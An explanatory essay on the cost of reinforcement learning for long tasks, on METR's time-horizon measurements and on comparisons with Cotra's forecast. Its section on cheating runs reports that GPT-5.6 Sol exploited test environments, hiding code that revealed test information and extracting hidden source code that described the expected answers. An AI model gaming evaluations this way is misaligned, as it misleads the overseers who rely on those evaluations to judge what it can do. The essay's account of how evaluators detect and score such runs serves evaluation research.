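If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, a pass provides 6.6 bits of information, but passes are so rare that the average is only 0.08 bits per episode. The average is the same for an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, because failures are then rare. This average depends only on the success rate, so a longer episode takes more compute without providing any more information about whether the agent did well.

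The philosopher Toby Ord argues in a 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that RL is extremely inefficient for frontier models, because each attempt at a task provides at most one bit of information. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a maths competition, and 23,000 after an update in May 2025. At that length, RL provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For agents whose episodes run to a million tokens, it provides less than one bit per million, while pretraining provides about three bits per token. Ord concludes that moving from pretraining to RL reduces the information a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and a million.

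Much of the information pretraining offers could in principle be useless or go unlearned, so Ord checks whether models have room to store it. He estimates that GPT-4 has about 10^12 parameters, which hold 3 × 10^13 bits, and was trained on about 10^13 tokens. That is three bits of storage per token, about the same as the information available. This suggests that models could be learning much of that information, though storage capacity doesn't show how much a network has learned.

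Counting tokens may even understate the difference in computing time. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that a model needs much less computing time to process an existing text than to write a new one, because it can read all the existing tokens at once but has to generate new ones one at a time. For long outputs, memory speed limits how fast it can generate them.

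One objection to Ord's argument is that RL has worked. OpenAI's o1 and o3 became far better at mathematics and programming through training that supplies a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining. If bits translated directly into ability, that training should have made very little difference. One explanation is that a pretrained model already knows many ways to approach a problem, so it needs few bits to learn which one to use. Picking one approach out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits. Learning the 1,000 approaches might take billions, but the model has already learned them in pretraining.

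Ord notes that developers could raise the one-bit ceiling by giving partial credit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could theoretically carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. He suggests that RL's low information rate limits how broadly a model improves more than how good it gets at the tasks it practises. DeepMind's early systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made them worse at learning another. Pretrained models often surprised their developers with abilities nobody had aimed for, and Ord expects this to happen less as more of the training is RL.

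This answer makes the argument less relevant to long tasks than it first appears. If RL can make a model very good at whatever it practises, then developers could train an agent to write five-hour programs despite the shortage of bits, but they would have to pay for separate training on each kind of long task. It is also unsettled how few bits are enough. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists as an open problem when pass-or-fail rewards give a model enough to learn from and when it needs richer feedback.

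In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that developers must spend 10,000 times as much computation on RL to match the gain from letting the finished model use 100 times as much on each task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Neither estimate isolates the effect of episode length. RL could have poor returns even on short tasks, or good returns on long ones that offer plenty of partial credit.

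### An experiment with adjustable horizons

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), Hilton, Tang and Schulman, then at OpenAI, tested the effect of horizon length more directly, with biological anchors in mind. They trained models of many sizes in three kinds of environment: three simple video games from the Procgen set (CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot, each in an easy and a hard version), a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and an artificial task based on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

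Game scores are awkward for comparing models, because going from 5 points to 10 may be much harder than going from 15 to 20. Hilton and colleagues therefore measured how good a model was by the least computation that any model of the same type would need to reach its score. They called this "intrinsic performance", I, and found that it followed a regular law:

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

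N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the environment, and the other symbols are constants fitted separately for each environment. Under this law, a model can fall short because it is too small or has had too little experience, and these shortfalls shrink by a constant factor every time N or E, respectively, doubles.

The best model size for a given compute budget is therefore proportional to the budget raised to some power x. Cotra's forecast describes the same relationship using α, the exponent for how data requirements grow with model size. If computation is proportional to parameters times data, α equals (1 − x)/x.

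| Environment | Exponent x | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen | 0.40 to 0.65 | 1.5 to 0.54 |
| Dota 2 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| MNIST task | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.52 to 0.25 |
| Language modelling, most careful measurement | 0.50 | 1 |

Cotra's α of 0.8 corresponds to an x of 0.56, well inside this range. But Hilton and colleagues warned against taking their exponents literally. They had not done a separate training run for each compute budget, and some of their models had not trained for long enough. An earlier measurement for language, made with a method more like theirs, had given 0.73 instead of the later 0.50. They thought careful measurement might give about 0.5 everywhere.

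Although the exponents were similar, a model of a given size had to train about 2,000 times as long on Dota 2 as on the MNIST task with the shortest horizon to use computation efficiently. By comparison, learning to generate small images takes about 20 times as much training as learning to generate text. Hilton and colleagues thought longer horizons might explain much of the difference between RL environments, and used the MNIST task to see whether this was plausible.

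In that task, the model sees a random digit at every step and gets a reward of 1 if it labels the digit correctly. Each digit is independent of the others, so an ideal learner would credit each reward only to the label just before it. The researchers deliberately made the algorithm credit each reward to earlier labels as well, with a discount factor of γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), where h is the horizon length. When h is 1, γ is 0 and each label is credited only with its own reward. They increased h up to 256, where γ is about 0.992 and nearly all of the reward credited to a label comes from later, unrelated digits.

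The variance of these irrelevant rewards is γ²/(1 − γ²) times the variance of a single reward. Substituting for γ gives (h + 1/h − 2)/4, which is zero when h is 1 and about 64 when h is 256. The variance of the whole policy gradient is therefore a fixed amount that comes from the task itself, plus an amount that rises almost in proportion to h. To cancel this noise, the model needs proportionally more data, so the experience required should be roughly:

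a + b × h

The number of digits each model had to see before it labelled 99% correctly was close to the value given by this formula. The fit was worse for short horizons and for the larger models, and at the very shortest horizons, lengthening the horizon seemed to help slightly. The researchers suspected that their training settings caused these deviations.

The fixed amount a makes a large difference to the forecast. Suppose a is 1,000 and b is 1. Raising the horizon from one step to 100 then increases the experience required by only 10%, and raising it to 10,000 increases it about elevenfold. Cotra's formula has no fixed amount, so the same changes would multiply the experience required by 100 and 10,000. The experience required becomes proportional to the horizon only once b × h is much larger than a, and Hilton and colleagues did not know whether this happens in any realistic task. If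 a is large for the sort of work a transformative AI would do, lengthening the horizon from a second to a year would multiply the experience required by much less than 30 million.

Other features of the experiment suggest that it understates how much training long tasks need. The MNIST task has no actions with delayed effects, and it requires no exploration, because the model gets a reward at every step and can guess the right label by luck one time in ten. Lengthening the horizon only adds noise, while a longer real task might also make success rare. Cotra's effective horizon is meant to cover both rare and noisy rewards. The experiment therefore supports a multiplier proportional to horizon length as one part of the extra training required, but it doesn't show how large the total is.

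All the models also began with random parameters. A person can score about 20 points on a slowed-down version of StarPilot after a few games, but Hilton and colleagues estimated that even an infinitely large model would need 18 million interactions, about 10,000 times as many as the person. Much of this training goes into learning to recognise what is on the screen, which the person can already do. In Dota 2, where the model gets structured data instead of pixels, they estimated that it needs 100 to 1,000 times as many interactions as a person. They expected the gap to be smaller for pretrained models.

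### What transfer does to the multiplier

The variance argument was also the main theoretical support Epoch found for what it called the horizon length hypothesis, the idea that a task's horizon predicts the computation needed to learn it. According to results from RL theory, longer horizons require proportionally more samples, mainly because gradient estimates get noisier. Epoch judged that the theory weakly favoured the hypothesis and that the experimental evidence was inconclusive.

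Even if the hypothesis is true, it applies only to fairly direct training, in which the model practises the long task from the start. A model needs fewer long attempts if it can transfer what it learned from other tasks or train on gradually harder versions of the task, and this weakens the multiplier. This is the basis of Epoch's objection to using H in forecasts. Language models were already trained in stages when Epoch raised it, and the stage in which they learn from human ratings arguably has a longer horizon than pretraining, since people rate a whole answer.

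A curriculum can also keep the number of attempts needed to succeed from growing exponentially with task length. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task more than a third of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. If practising 100-step tasks raises its per-step reliability to 99.9%, it will complete 1,000-step tasks about as often as it first completed the shorter ones. This works only if the longer task is made of the same kinds of steps as the shorter one. If some necessary skill comes up only after step 500, the agent gets no practice at it until it attempts something that long.

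### Theory in which length matters less

Some theoretical work suggests that long horizons are not the main difficulty even for direct training. In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes an agent needs must rise at least in proportion to the horizon, even if the maximum total reward stays the same, as it did for all methods known at the time. Wang, Du and colleagues disproved the conjecture in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) by describing an algorithm for which the number of episodes rises only with a power of the logarithm of the horizon.

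The algorithm needs fewer episodes because it reuses experience. Whenever it takes an action in some state, it records what happened next. It can often evaluate a new strategy by building an imaginary episode from these records, using each record only once. It runs a real episode only if it is likely to run out of records.

This guarantee requires a finite list of states that the agent can recognise when it sees them again. Its upper limit on the number of episodes includes a factor of roughly S⁵A⁴, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. With only 1,000 states and ten actions, this factor is 10^19. The true requirement could be far lower, but the limit is not useful for an agent whose state includes everything it has read and written so far. The guarantee also doesn't limit computation. The algorithm has to evaluate an enormous set of strategies, so it could take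 an impractical amount of computation even if it needed very few episodes.

The result is also easier to reconcile with Cotra's formula than the paper's title suggests. Wang and colleagues showed that, in their setting, an agent needs hardly any more episodes to learn a longer task. Each episode is still T steps long, so total experience rises slightly faster than T. Cotra's formula likewise accounts for longer episodes but not for a larger number of them.

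Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, wanted a measure that would predict which games common RL algorithms can solve. In the worst case, only one sequence of actions earns any reward, and an agent choosing among A actions at each of T steps may have to try about half of the A^T sequences to find it. Yet these algorithms explore more or less at random and still solve many games hundreds of steps long.

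They analysed a simple algorithm. At each step, it tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, finishes each one m times with random play, and keeps the opening action of the sequence with the best average result. It needs about T² × A^k × m steps of experience, which one can also write as T² × A^H, where:

H = k + log_A m

Laidlaw and colleagues call the smallest H that works the "effective horizon". If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, random play almost never finds it, so m has to be huge and H is about as large as T. If every correct action earns a point immediately, H is close to 1, apart from a term that grows with the logarithm of T. H is just as small if the agent gets all its points at the end, as in the earlier example of T decisions and a total score. Each correct decision still raises the average final score by one point, however randomly the agent plays afterwards,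 so the agent can compare its options without planning to the end. The task can therefore be exponentially hard when the reward requires every step to be right, but delay alone does not make it so.

The paper tests this on 155 short environments from Atari, Procgen and a set of grid worlds, each 10 to 200 steps long, after mapping every possible state. In 104 of them, an agent would play perfectly if it always chose the action with the best average result under random play afterwards. PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, learned to play perfectly in 80 of these 104 environments and in only 15 of the other 51. Predictions based on H had a correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, where H is at most 10.2, the worst-case formula predicts about 10^25 steps of experience and the formula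 with H predicts roughly 200 million. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

Laidlaw and Cotra use "effective horizon" to mean different things. Cotra's is an amount of experience, measured in subjective seconds, that multiplies the amount of training required. Laidlaw's is a number of steps that appears as an exponent, so in a game with three actions, each additional step triples the amount of training required. A year-long project with a detailed score at the end could have a very long horizon by Cotra's definition and a very short one by Laidlaw's.

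The analysis covers only environments without chance events, where an agent can in principle memorise a winning sequence of actions, and it does not account for an agent applying what it learned in one situation to a similar one. It also gives little reason for optimism about an agent that starts by acting at random and has to write text. If each token is an action, there are about 100,000 possible actions at each step, and looking one step further ahead would multiply the work required by 100,000.

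But the effective horizon can also be defined with a policy that has already been trained. Laidlaw and colleagues replaced random play with policies learned from human data or from similar games, and the new values of H predicted how much this head start helped PPO in 82 of their environments. A pretrained language model has a similar head start, since it rarely gives more than a few of the 100,000 tokens a substantial probability at each step. Nobody can calculate how short this makes the effective horizon of a five-hour programming job, because the calculation requires a map of every state the job could reach.

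## How task time horizons are measured and how fast they have grown

METR tests finished models on many tasks of different lengths and summarises their success rates as a task time horizon. METR estimates that the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview three years later. Comparisons between Cotra's forecast and what happened next usually rely on these estimates, so it matters how METR produces them and how wrong they could be.

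### From working time to a success curve

METR's tasks come from three collections: HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA, a set of very short tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. To find out how long a task takes, METR usually pays people to do it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. These testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

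A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives a single very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

METR then connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and passes back the results. Staff first test scaffolds on a small, separate set of tasks, so that the model does not fail the real ones for trivial reasons. In the main test, the model attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. The thousand or so runs could finish in a day, but METR says the process typically takes at least one or two weeks, because equipment breaks and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

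The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, p, from the human time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. When t equals h, the right side is zero, so the odds are even and p is 50%, which makes h the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how much the odds fall each time the task length doubles.

### A worked example

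Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes on METR's original suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two horizons are enough to determine the model's fitted curve of success rate against task length.

At an 80% success rate, the odds of success are four to one, and ln 4 is 1.39. The 50% horizon of 289 minutes is 10.7 times as long as the 80% horizon of 27 minutes, or 3.42 doublings. The slope β is therefore 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41. Each time a task gets twice as long, the odds of success fall by about a third.

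A 16-hour task lasts 960 minutes, which is 1.73 doublings beyond the 50% horizon. The log-odds of success are then −0.41 × 1.73, or about −0.70, which means odds of one to two. The curve predicts that Opus 4.5 will complete about a third of 16-hour tasks, although its 50% horizon is less than five hours.

This decline is much slower than we would expect if the agent had a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work. The table compares the two rates of decline, using the same 50% horizon for both.

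| Human time | METR-style curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 99.8% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

The curve is flatter partly because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. For example, METR reports that among tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate is therefore an average over tasks of different difficulty, and someone who knows which kind of task they have can often predict the outcome much better than a coin toss.

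The calculation also depends on the 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which is uncertain. The Decoder points out that older models had about the same 80% horizon and infers that Opus 4.5 was better mainly at longer tasks. But a few unlucky failures on short tasks could have produced the same figure. If the true 80% horizon were 54 minutes, the predicted success rate on 16-hour tasks would be 27% instead of 33%.

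### Why 50%

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considers a 50% success rate too low a bar. He argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the main problem with generative AI has always been reliability, which a graph of 50% success does not address. He would like to see results for 95% or 99%.

On the curve for Opus 4.5, the 95% horizon is about two minutes and the 99% horizon about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and it is hard to time people reliably on tasks that take a few seconds. A couple of broken tasks could also change the result completely, because a model with a true success rate of 99% fails only one run in 100.

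METR also replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. If so, the choice of threshold affects the length of task a model can do today but has little effect on the doubling time. The evidence covers only 50% and 80%, so Marcus can reasonably say that nobody knows whether the 99% horizon will keep rising.

Naam is also right that METR's tasks have more room to measure new models at the 80% threshold. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he reads Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon from METR's chart as four hours, when its 50% horizon had reached the limit of what the tasks could measure.

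### The series since GPT-4

METR published its first series in March 2025 and replaced it in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). The table gives TH1.1 values for models that set a record time horizon or came close.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | Not applied |
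| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32 to 106 min | Not applied |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | Not applied |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 41 min | 58 min to 2 h 50 min | Not applied |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | Not applied |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | Not applied |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5 to 66 h | Applied |
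| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 h | Lower bound only | Applied |

The correction, made on 3 March 2026, fixed a mistake in how METR had applied regularisation, a penalty that statisticians add to a fit to keep its parameters from taking extreme values. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a METR note from the same month, reports that it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A penalty that makes the curve too flat would produce an error in this direction, because if a model succeeds on most tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The 2025 values in the table are therefore probably somewhat too high compared with the last two rows.

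A 20% correction is small compared with the intervals. For Opus 4.5, the interval ran from under two hours to 21 hours on METR's original suite, and from about three hours to 12 on the larger TH1.1 suite.

The series also leaves out many models. As of August 2026, METR had published no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. METR has limited staff and prioritizes evaluations that people use to assess the risks of autonomous AI.

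### What changed between the first two suites

For TH1.1, METR revised 53 tasks, removed 15 and added 73, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Most of the revisions and removals dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors, or tasks that a model could easily pass by cheating. METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, a widely used system from the UK AI Security Institute.

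These changes raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and lowered those of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. The new values mostly lie within the old confidence intervals, but the estimated growth is steeper because the estimates for early models fell and those for later models rose.

METR checked how much of this came from the new software. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes under Vivaria to 164 under Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. But METR found a statistically significant difference in scores for only two of the five models it compared, o3 and GPT-4o, which both did better under Vivaria. On the new tasks, each of the three models METR ran under both systems had nearly the same horizon in both. Most of the change therefore came from the tasks and from chance.

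### Competing doubling times

Published doubling times range from about seven months to less than three, mainly because they cover different periods.

| Doubling time | Models released | Tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (interval 162 to 223) | 2019 to 2025 | Original suite | 3.6 times |
| 165 days (129 to 211) | Since 2023 | Original suite | 4.6 times |
| 131 days (107 to 161) | Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 6.9 times |
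| 109 days | Since 2024 | Original suite | 10 times |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 17 times |
| 3.6 months | Through 2026 | TH1.1 and TH2 | 10 times |

The 196-day figure is the "seven months" that METR announced in March 2025. It hardly changed with TH1.1, but this is weak confirmation, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and instead combined their old values with new ones for later models. The combined points also fit an exponential trend slightly less well than before.

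The fits that start in 2023 or 2024 leave out these early models. TH1.1 covers only 14 models, 11 of which were the best of their time, so the 89-day figure depends on fewer than 11 points. METR gives no interval for it. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about the TH1.1 release, puts recent growth at tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The tenfold rate corresponds to a doubling time of 110 days, a more cautious estimate than METR's 89 days.

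METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and runs and refitting the trend to each. The intervals indicate how much the result might change with an entirely different set of tasks. But most tasks in TH1.1 were also in the original suite, so results from the two suites should agree more closely than the intervals suggest. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and that the two suites therefore measure slightly different trends.

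The latest estimate is a doubling time of 3.6 months, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026. The estimate combines TH1.1 with TH2, a newer set of longer tasks. METR's headline figure in 2025 was seven months, but press accounts of the update, such as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), often compared the new estimate with an original doubling time of four months. Four months matches the later fits to models released since 2023.

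*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The figure is second-hand and rounded, but it allows a rough check on the doubling times. OpenAI began to release Astra about 283 days after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Over that period, doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days would predict horizons of about 14, 24 and 48 hours, respectively. A 40-hour working week falls between the predictions of the two faster trends and well above that of the trend METR announced in 2025.

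### Whether growth has accelerated

A shorter doubling time for recent models could mean that progress sped up around 2024, or it could be chance. In its 2025 paper, METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends (in a hyperbolic trend, the doubling time keeps shrinking). The exponential fitted best for models released up to March 2025. METR also rejects fitting an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential. Small changes in the data would lead to very different estimates of where growth ends.

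A year later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures of AI capability by fitting several curves to part of the data and comparing how well each predicted the rest. This carries less risk of mistaking noise for a new trend than drawing a line through the newest points, because a curve that follows the noise will predict new data badly. The paper finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That would explain a change around 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model.

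The early months of 2026 are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, about twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that this result did much to make progress seem to be accelerating. But David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy". The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from five hours to 66, so its horizon could be no longer than GPT-5.2's central estimate of about six hours, or eleven times as long.

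### Too few long tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further up than down because METR had few tasks that the model could not do. METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it. If a model completes most of the longest tasks in the suite, the curve reaches 50% somewhere beyond them. The curve's slope at shorter lengths then determines where, and a slightly flatter slope can add many hours to the estimate.

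The original suite was not designed to measure horizons this long. Most of the tasks behind its estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). TH1.1 raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR warned at its release that relatively few tasks remained that the best models could not do. In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it put a notice on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

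This is why METR's figure for Mythos Preview is "at least 16 hours". Other accounts of the result were less careful about the direction of the uncertainty. Marcus writes that models were "up to sixteen hours", while Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives roughly 16 hours and mentions METR's warning about noise. The lower bound shows that the horizon grew a great deal after the end of 2025, when the leading model, GPT-5.2, had a horizon of about six hours, but it doesn't show whether growth sped up or slowed down afterwards.

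METR built TH2 to address this problem. The new suite adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the earlier suites, along with more open-ended ones. Long tasks are expensive to build and even more expensive to time. If three programmers each spend two weeks on one task, METR has paid for six weeks of skilled work to learn how long that task takes. The new suite can therefore measure longer time horizons, but its results depend more on estimates of how long tasks take people.

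### Estimated human times

TH1.1 has 31 tasks that METR lists at eight hours or more. METR measured how long five of them took people to complete and estimated the times for the other 26. In the original suite, six of the 14 tasks of this length had measured times, so the share fell from 43% to 16% just as models began to complete such tasks.

If METR overestimates these times by the same factor for every task, all the horizons are too long by that factor, but the doubling time is unaffected. Errors that affect only the long tasks do change the doubling time. For example, the horizon grew about 91-fold, or 6.5 doublings, from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 were half the published value and GPT-4's were correct, there would have been 5.5 doublings in the same period, and the doubling time would be 18% longer. That change is noticeable but much smaller than the difference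 between METR's seven-month doubling time and its later figures.

Even measured times are open to dispute. METR says its times are probably too long because its testers lack the background that professionals have in their own jobs. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Naam reports estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow tenfold in about a year. If specialists are ten times faster on tasks of all lengths, an agent would therefore reach a given horizon, measured by experienced employees' times, about a year later than METR's chart shows.

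Counting only successful attempts can make the times too short instead. If one tester completes a hard task in five hours and two others give up after eight, METR records five hours. More people presumably fail at long tasks, so the times for those tasks are more likely to be too short, which would make the horizon's growth look slower than it was.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects more broadly that the human times come from a very small and unrepresentative group of METR's peers. METR's description of its testers addresses doubts about their competence, but a few highly educated contractors could still be faster or slower than programmers in general. Witkin also argues that the tasks are so artificial that the graph provides almost no information about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He draws on METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work. Every task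 has an answer that can be scored automatically, none involves other agents, few require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for mistakes.

These differences matter a great deal for predictions about jobs, but less for whether models could learn long tasks without enormous amounts of long-horizon training. A model that debugs a complicated program that would take a person ten hours to debug has done a long task, even if the program had a tidy specification. Agents do worse on messier work, and OpenAI's figures for its researchers' tasks show much lower success rates than METR's curves would suggest.

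### Runs in which the model cheats

A model can also pass a task by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a forbidden strategy, instead of solving the problem within the intended limits. METR looks for such runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs.

Cheating became a serious problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested before OpenAI released it. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with ReAct, its simple scaffold. In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

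METR calculated three different horizons for the model, depending on how it scored these runs, and did not regard the figures as robust. A hypothetical agent might honestly complete 40% of its runs on 16-hour tasks, cheat in 30% and fail in 30%. Its success rate would be 40% if cheating counted as failure, 57% if the cheating runs were excluded, and 70% if cheating counted as success. With the slope from the Opus 4.5 example, these rates correspond to horizons of 8, 26 and 68 hours.

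Counting a cheating run as a failure makes sense if the question is whether the agent can do the work, because the run provides no evidence that it can. But this assumes that the agent would have failed if it had tried honestly, and it may have cheated on tasks it could have solved. Leaving the runs out assumes that cheating is unrelated to difficulty, which is doubtful, since an agent has more reason to look for a shortcut when it is stuck. Counting them as successes measures how often the agent can pass by any means, which is a poor measure of programming ability, although finding hidden tests also takes considerable skill.

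METR also notes that the prompts in its scaffold can affect how often a model cheats. The measured horizon may therefore change with the wording of a prompt, even if the model's abilities do not. METR wrote its post about GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve it.

### Whether every doubling is equally hard

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so the distance from 3 minutes to 30 is the same as the distance from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In an October 2026 reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian finds that the first of these tenfold jumps is easier for AI than the second.

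If each tenfold increase in the horizon requires a larger improvement in the model than the last, a constant doubling time means that models are improving faster and faster. This also makes the trend riskier to extrapolate. If models instead improved at a steady rate, on a scale that made these improvements comparable, their horizons would take longer and longer to double. The straight line on METR's chart fits the data so far, but nothing in the method guarantees that it will continue.

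METR's doubling times are more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves, according to a robustness check posted on LessWrong on 29 November 2026. Alternative analyses change the doubling times by less than 10% but the horizons by a factor of about two, as one would expect if most of the analytical choices move all the models up or down together. A factor of two is one doubling, or about three and a half months at the recent pace. This uncertainty is too large to tell from the chart whether a particular model can do 20 hours of work or 40, but it makes little difference to the conclusion that horizons have grown roughly tenfold in a year.

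The check covers only the analysis of METR's tasks, so it cannot show how far the trend applies to other work. METR has found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but horizons at any given time differ widely between fields. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a horizon of a working week in software could have a horizon of a few minutes elsewhere.

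## How models learned long tasks without the predicted training cost

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours when Anthropic released it in February 2026. If Cotra's effective horizon is taken to mean the length of the task, her formula predicts that training such a model would require far more compute than the largest known training runs used. Most of the gap probably comes from how developers combine pretraining with RL.

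### An illustration with a 12-hour horizon

Assume that the model has 100 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for any given token. (Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time.) At two FLOP per parameter for each token and three tokens per subjective second, F is 6 × 10^11 FLOP. The number of data points is 1,700 × (10^11)^0.8, or about 1.1 trillion. If each lasts 12 hours, or 43,200 seconds, the training cost is:

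6 × 10^11 × 43,200 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 3 × 10^28 FLOP

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *How far can reasoning models scale* puts the largest training runs at more than 10^26 FLOP. Even if the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the formula's result would be more than 50 times as high.

This comparison depends heavily on the assumed size of the model. A larger model needs more FLOP per second and more data points, so in the formula a model one-tenth the size takes about one sixty-third as much compute to train. That would be 4 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly what developers already had the budget for. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes or training budgets of their 2026 models, so nobody outside the companies can do the calculation properly.

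The illustration also does not test the formula as Cotra meant it, because her H describes feedback during training, while the 12 hours describe tasks that the finished model can do half the time. The result only makes it unlikely that Anthropic trained a model of this size on a trillion data points of 12 hours each. Solving the formula for H with the same model gives an effective horizon of about two and a half minutes at 10^26 FLOP and 13 minutes at 5 × 10^26, both in Cotra's short range.

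### Most of the feedback comes from text

The great majority of a model's data points are single tokens of text, which keeps the average horizon short. If 0.1% of the data points last 12 hours and the rest last one second, the average is:

0.001 × 43,200 + 0.999 × 1 ≈ 44 seconds

With this horizon, the model in the illustration would cost about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, well within the budgets of 2025.

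Even 0.1% is more long experience than developers seem to pay for, because the 12-hour data points in this example use about 98% of the compute. Suppose that a developer trains a model on N tokens of text and then on M episodes of L tokens each. Measured in tokens, the average horizon is:

H = (N + M × L) / (N + M) ≈ 1 + (M × L) / N

The approximation works because there are far fewer episodes than tokens of text. M × L is the total number of RL tokens, so the average horizon depends on how much RL the developer does relative to pretraining, and hardly at all on episode length. If the model processes as many tokens in RL as in pretraining, the average horizon is about two tokens, or less than one subjective second. In the illustration, an even split between one-second and 12-hour data would include about 25 million 12-hour data points alongside the trillion short ones.

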